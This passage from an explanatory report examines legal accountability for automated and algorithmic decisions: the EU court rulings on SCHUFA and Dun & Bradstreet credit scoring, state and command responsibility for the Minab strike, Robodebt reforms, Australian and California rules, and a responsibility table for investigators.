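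The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. This closed a responsibility gap that contracts had created. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, nobody would have to explain anything, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could always say that it had decided nothing.

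The ruling gives no figure for "strongly", but an investigator can measure the influence. She can ask how many applicants with low scores got a loan anyway, and compare applicants just above and just below the threshold whose files are otherwise similar. If nearly everyone just below the threshold is refused and nearly everyone just above it is accepted, the employee who signs has little effect on the decision. An agency that both calculates a score and acts on it could argue that the SCHUFA case doesn't apply because it involved two companies, but the judges' worry about evasion suggests that this argument would be weak.

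A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with how an automated decision must be explained. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually used on her data to reach the result. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not, because she could not understand it.

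This is the one-fact-at-a-time test used to recover risk scores, but here the company runs it. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the customer's interest against the company's. A national law can't rule out access in advance. Civio fought for seven years over BOSCO's code, while a refused customer can now ask for an explanation of her own case under an existing rule. That explanation doesn't replace access to the code, though, because an explanation of one refusal won't reveal that a program refuses all widows.

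European police forces and criminal courts fall under a separate directive with weaker rights, and the GDPR does not cover national defense. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to clarify when automated decisions are allowed. The text may therefore change, and an investigator should use the version in force on the day of the decision. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restrictions on automated decisions, but it defined these as decisions without "meaningful human involvement", so what the reviewer did still matters.

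### Responsibility for attacks

Under international law, a state answers for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. It is responsible whenever conduct attributable to it breaks one of its obligations. One obligation is to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty that spells this out, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the duty customary law, which binds states regardless of treaties. At Minab, the UN mission could find the United States responsible without first deciding whether the fault lay in a database, in Maven or with a tired analyst.

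A state that breaks the rule owes reparation, but the injured state may have difficulty collecting it because international courts can usually hear a case only if both states have accepted their jurisdiction.

Convicting a person also requires proof of their state of mind. An officer who honestly believed he was bombing a barracks did not intend to attack a school. Prosecutors would have to show that he was at least reckless, and not all courts accept recklessness as sufficient. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge.

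Under the command responsibility rule in the court's statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and didn't take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or have them investigated. Software isn't one of the commander's forces and can't commit a crime. If every analyst below him made an honest mistake, there may have been no crime for him to prevent. This is the closest the law comes to Sparrow's gap, and it can occur with a paper list as well as with software.

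Prosecutors can then look at what the commander did himself, such as whether he approved targets that he knew nobody had checked. Repeated errors make it easier to prove what he knew. After the first report of a house bombed when the target was out, a commander knows that his procedure has that fault, and he can't plead ignorance if he changes nothing and it happens again.

A commentary in Responsible Statecraft argues that algorithmic targeting undermines all of this, because the law assumes that a person can state the facts that made him believe a target was military, and nobody can do that when the software is opaque. That may be true of an officer who has only a score from Lavender. It isn't true of Minab, where the factual basis was an incorrect database entry that anyone with access could read.

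Even where the law can hold individuals responsible, governments often don't use it. The American military disciplined 16 people over the 2015 strike on the hospital in Afghanistan without bringing criminal charges, and punished nobody for the 2021 strike that killed ten civilians. No one could blame a learning machine for either outcome. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) opens with Admiral Hyman Rickover's 1961 testimony that a person who delegates responsibility still has it. Filler regards both fear of runaway machines and faith in faster data processing as distractions from more immediate dangers. The record in Afghanistan suggests that one of those dangers is that a military will investigate a mistake and then hold almost nobody to account.

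### Rules for any computer program

Most of the law that settled the cases described here would have applied whether or not the system was AI. Averaging was unlawful under Australian social security law. The selection of Dutch students broke the rules against discrimination, and Michigan's fraud findings violated the state constitution's guarantee of due process. The GDPR and the laws of war also apply whatever technique a system uses. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, so an official who proves that a system isn't AI avoids that statute but is still subject to nearly all the other relevant law.

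Some recent reforms follow the same pattern. A 2024 amendment to Australia's Privacy Act is due to take effect on 10 December 2026. Organizations covered by the act will then have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions their computer programs make that significantly affect people's rights or interests, and what kinds of personal information the programs use to make them. The requirement also covers programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to a decision that a person makes. A program that applies an averaging formula plainly counts. But a privacy policy describes decisions only in general terms, so a woman couldn't use it to find out why she got a bill.

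The royal commission on Robodebt went further and asked for a consistent legal framework for automation across government, with a clear route for challenging decisions, plain explanations on departments' websites, and a body to monitor and audit the systems. The government accepted the idea of a framework, and the Attorney-General's Department held a public consultation on it from November 2024 to January 2025. The details will matter a great deal, because if departments had only been required to announce that a decision was automated, Robodebt's recipients would have learned nothing beyond what they already suspected.

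California's privacy regulator has written rules for private businesses that use automated technology in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. The rules are due to apply from January 2027. They exempt databases, calculators and spreadsheets only if these do not replace human decision-making. The state's inventory law for its own agencies excludes databases and calculators outright. A landlord who uses a spreadsheet to reject tenants may therefore have to explain more than a California agency that does the same.

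### A table to fill in

An investigator can bring these accounts together by recording who made each choice. Every entry should name a person or an office, not "the system", "the algorithm" or a product, and include a date and a document. If several people shared a choice, she should list them all and say what each could have changed.

She should separate what people knew, which requires a record they received or wrote, from what they should have known, which requires a reason such as a tribunal's ruling or a warning about similar cases. If nobody had the job of setting a threshold or checking the data, she should write that down, because an empty row is often the most useful finding in the table. She should also ask who had the authority to appoint someone, which is a question of Thompson's design responsibility.

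The third column shows how much of the Minab strike the public record explains. The last is for the case under investigation.

| Question | Records to request | Minab, from the public record | Name, office, date and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the rule? | Specification, prompt, approval memo | How Maven came to recommend the site is not public | |
| Who chose and maintained the data? | Database log, data contract | The Defense Intelligence Agency, according to one account; no official's name is public | |
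| Who set the threshold? | Change log, budget papers | No limit on the age of a target entry has come to light | |
| Who decided to use the system for this purpose? | Purchase approval, operational order | Central Command used Maven; who allowed staff to rely on it to catch old records is not public | |
| Who designed the review, and who carried it out? | Staffing plan, manual, opening and approval times | Central Command reviewed its targets, but whether it vetted the intelligence is unclear | |
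| Who knew of errors, and when? | Emails, complaints, audits, court rulings | An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019; senior officials reportedly ignored general warnings | |
| Who could have stopped it? | Delegations of authority, final approval | The commander who approved the target, whose name is not public | |
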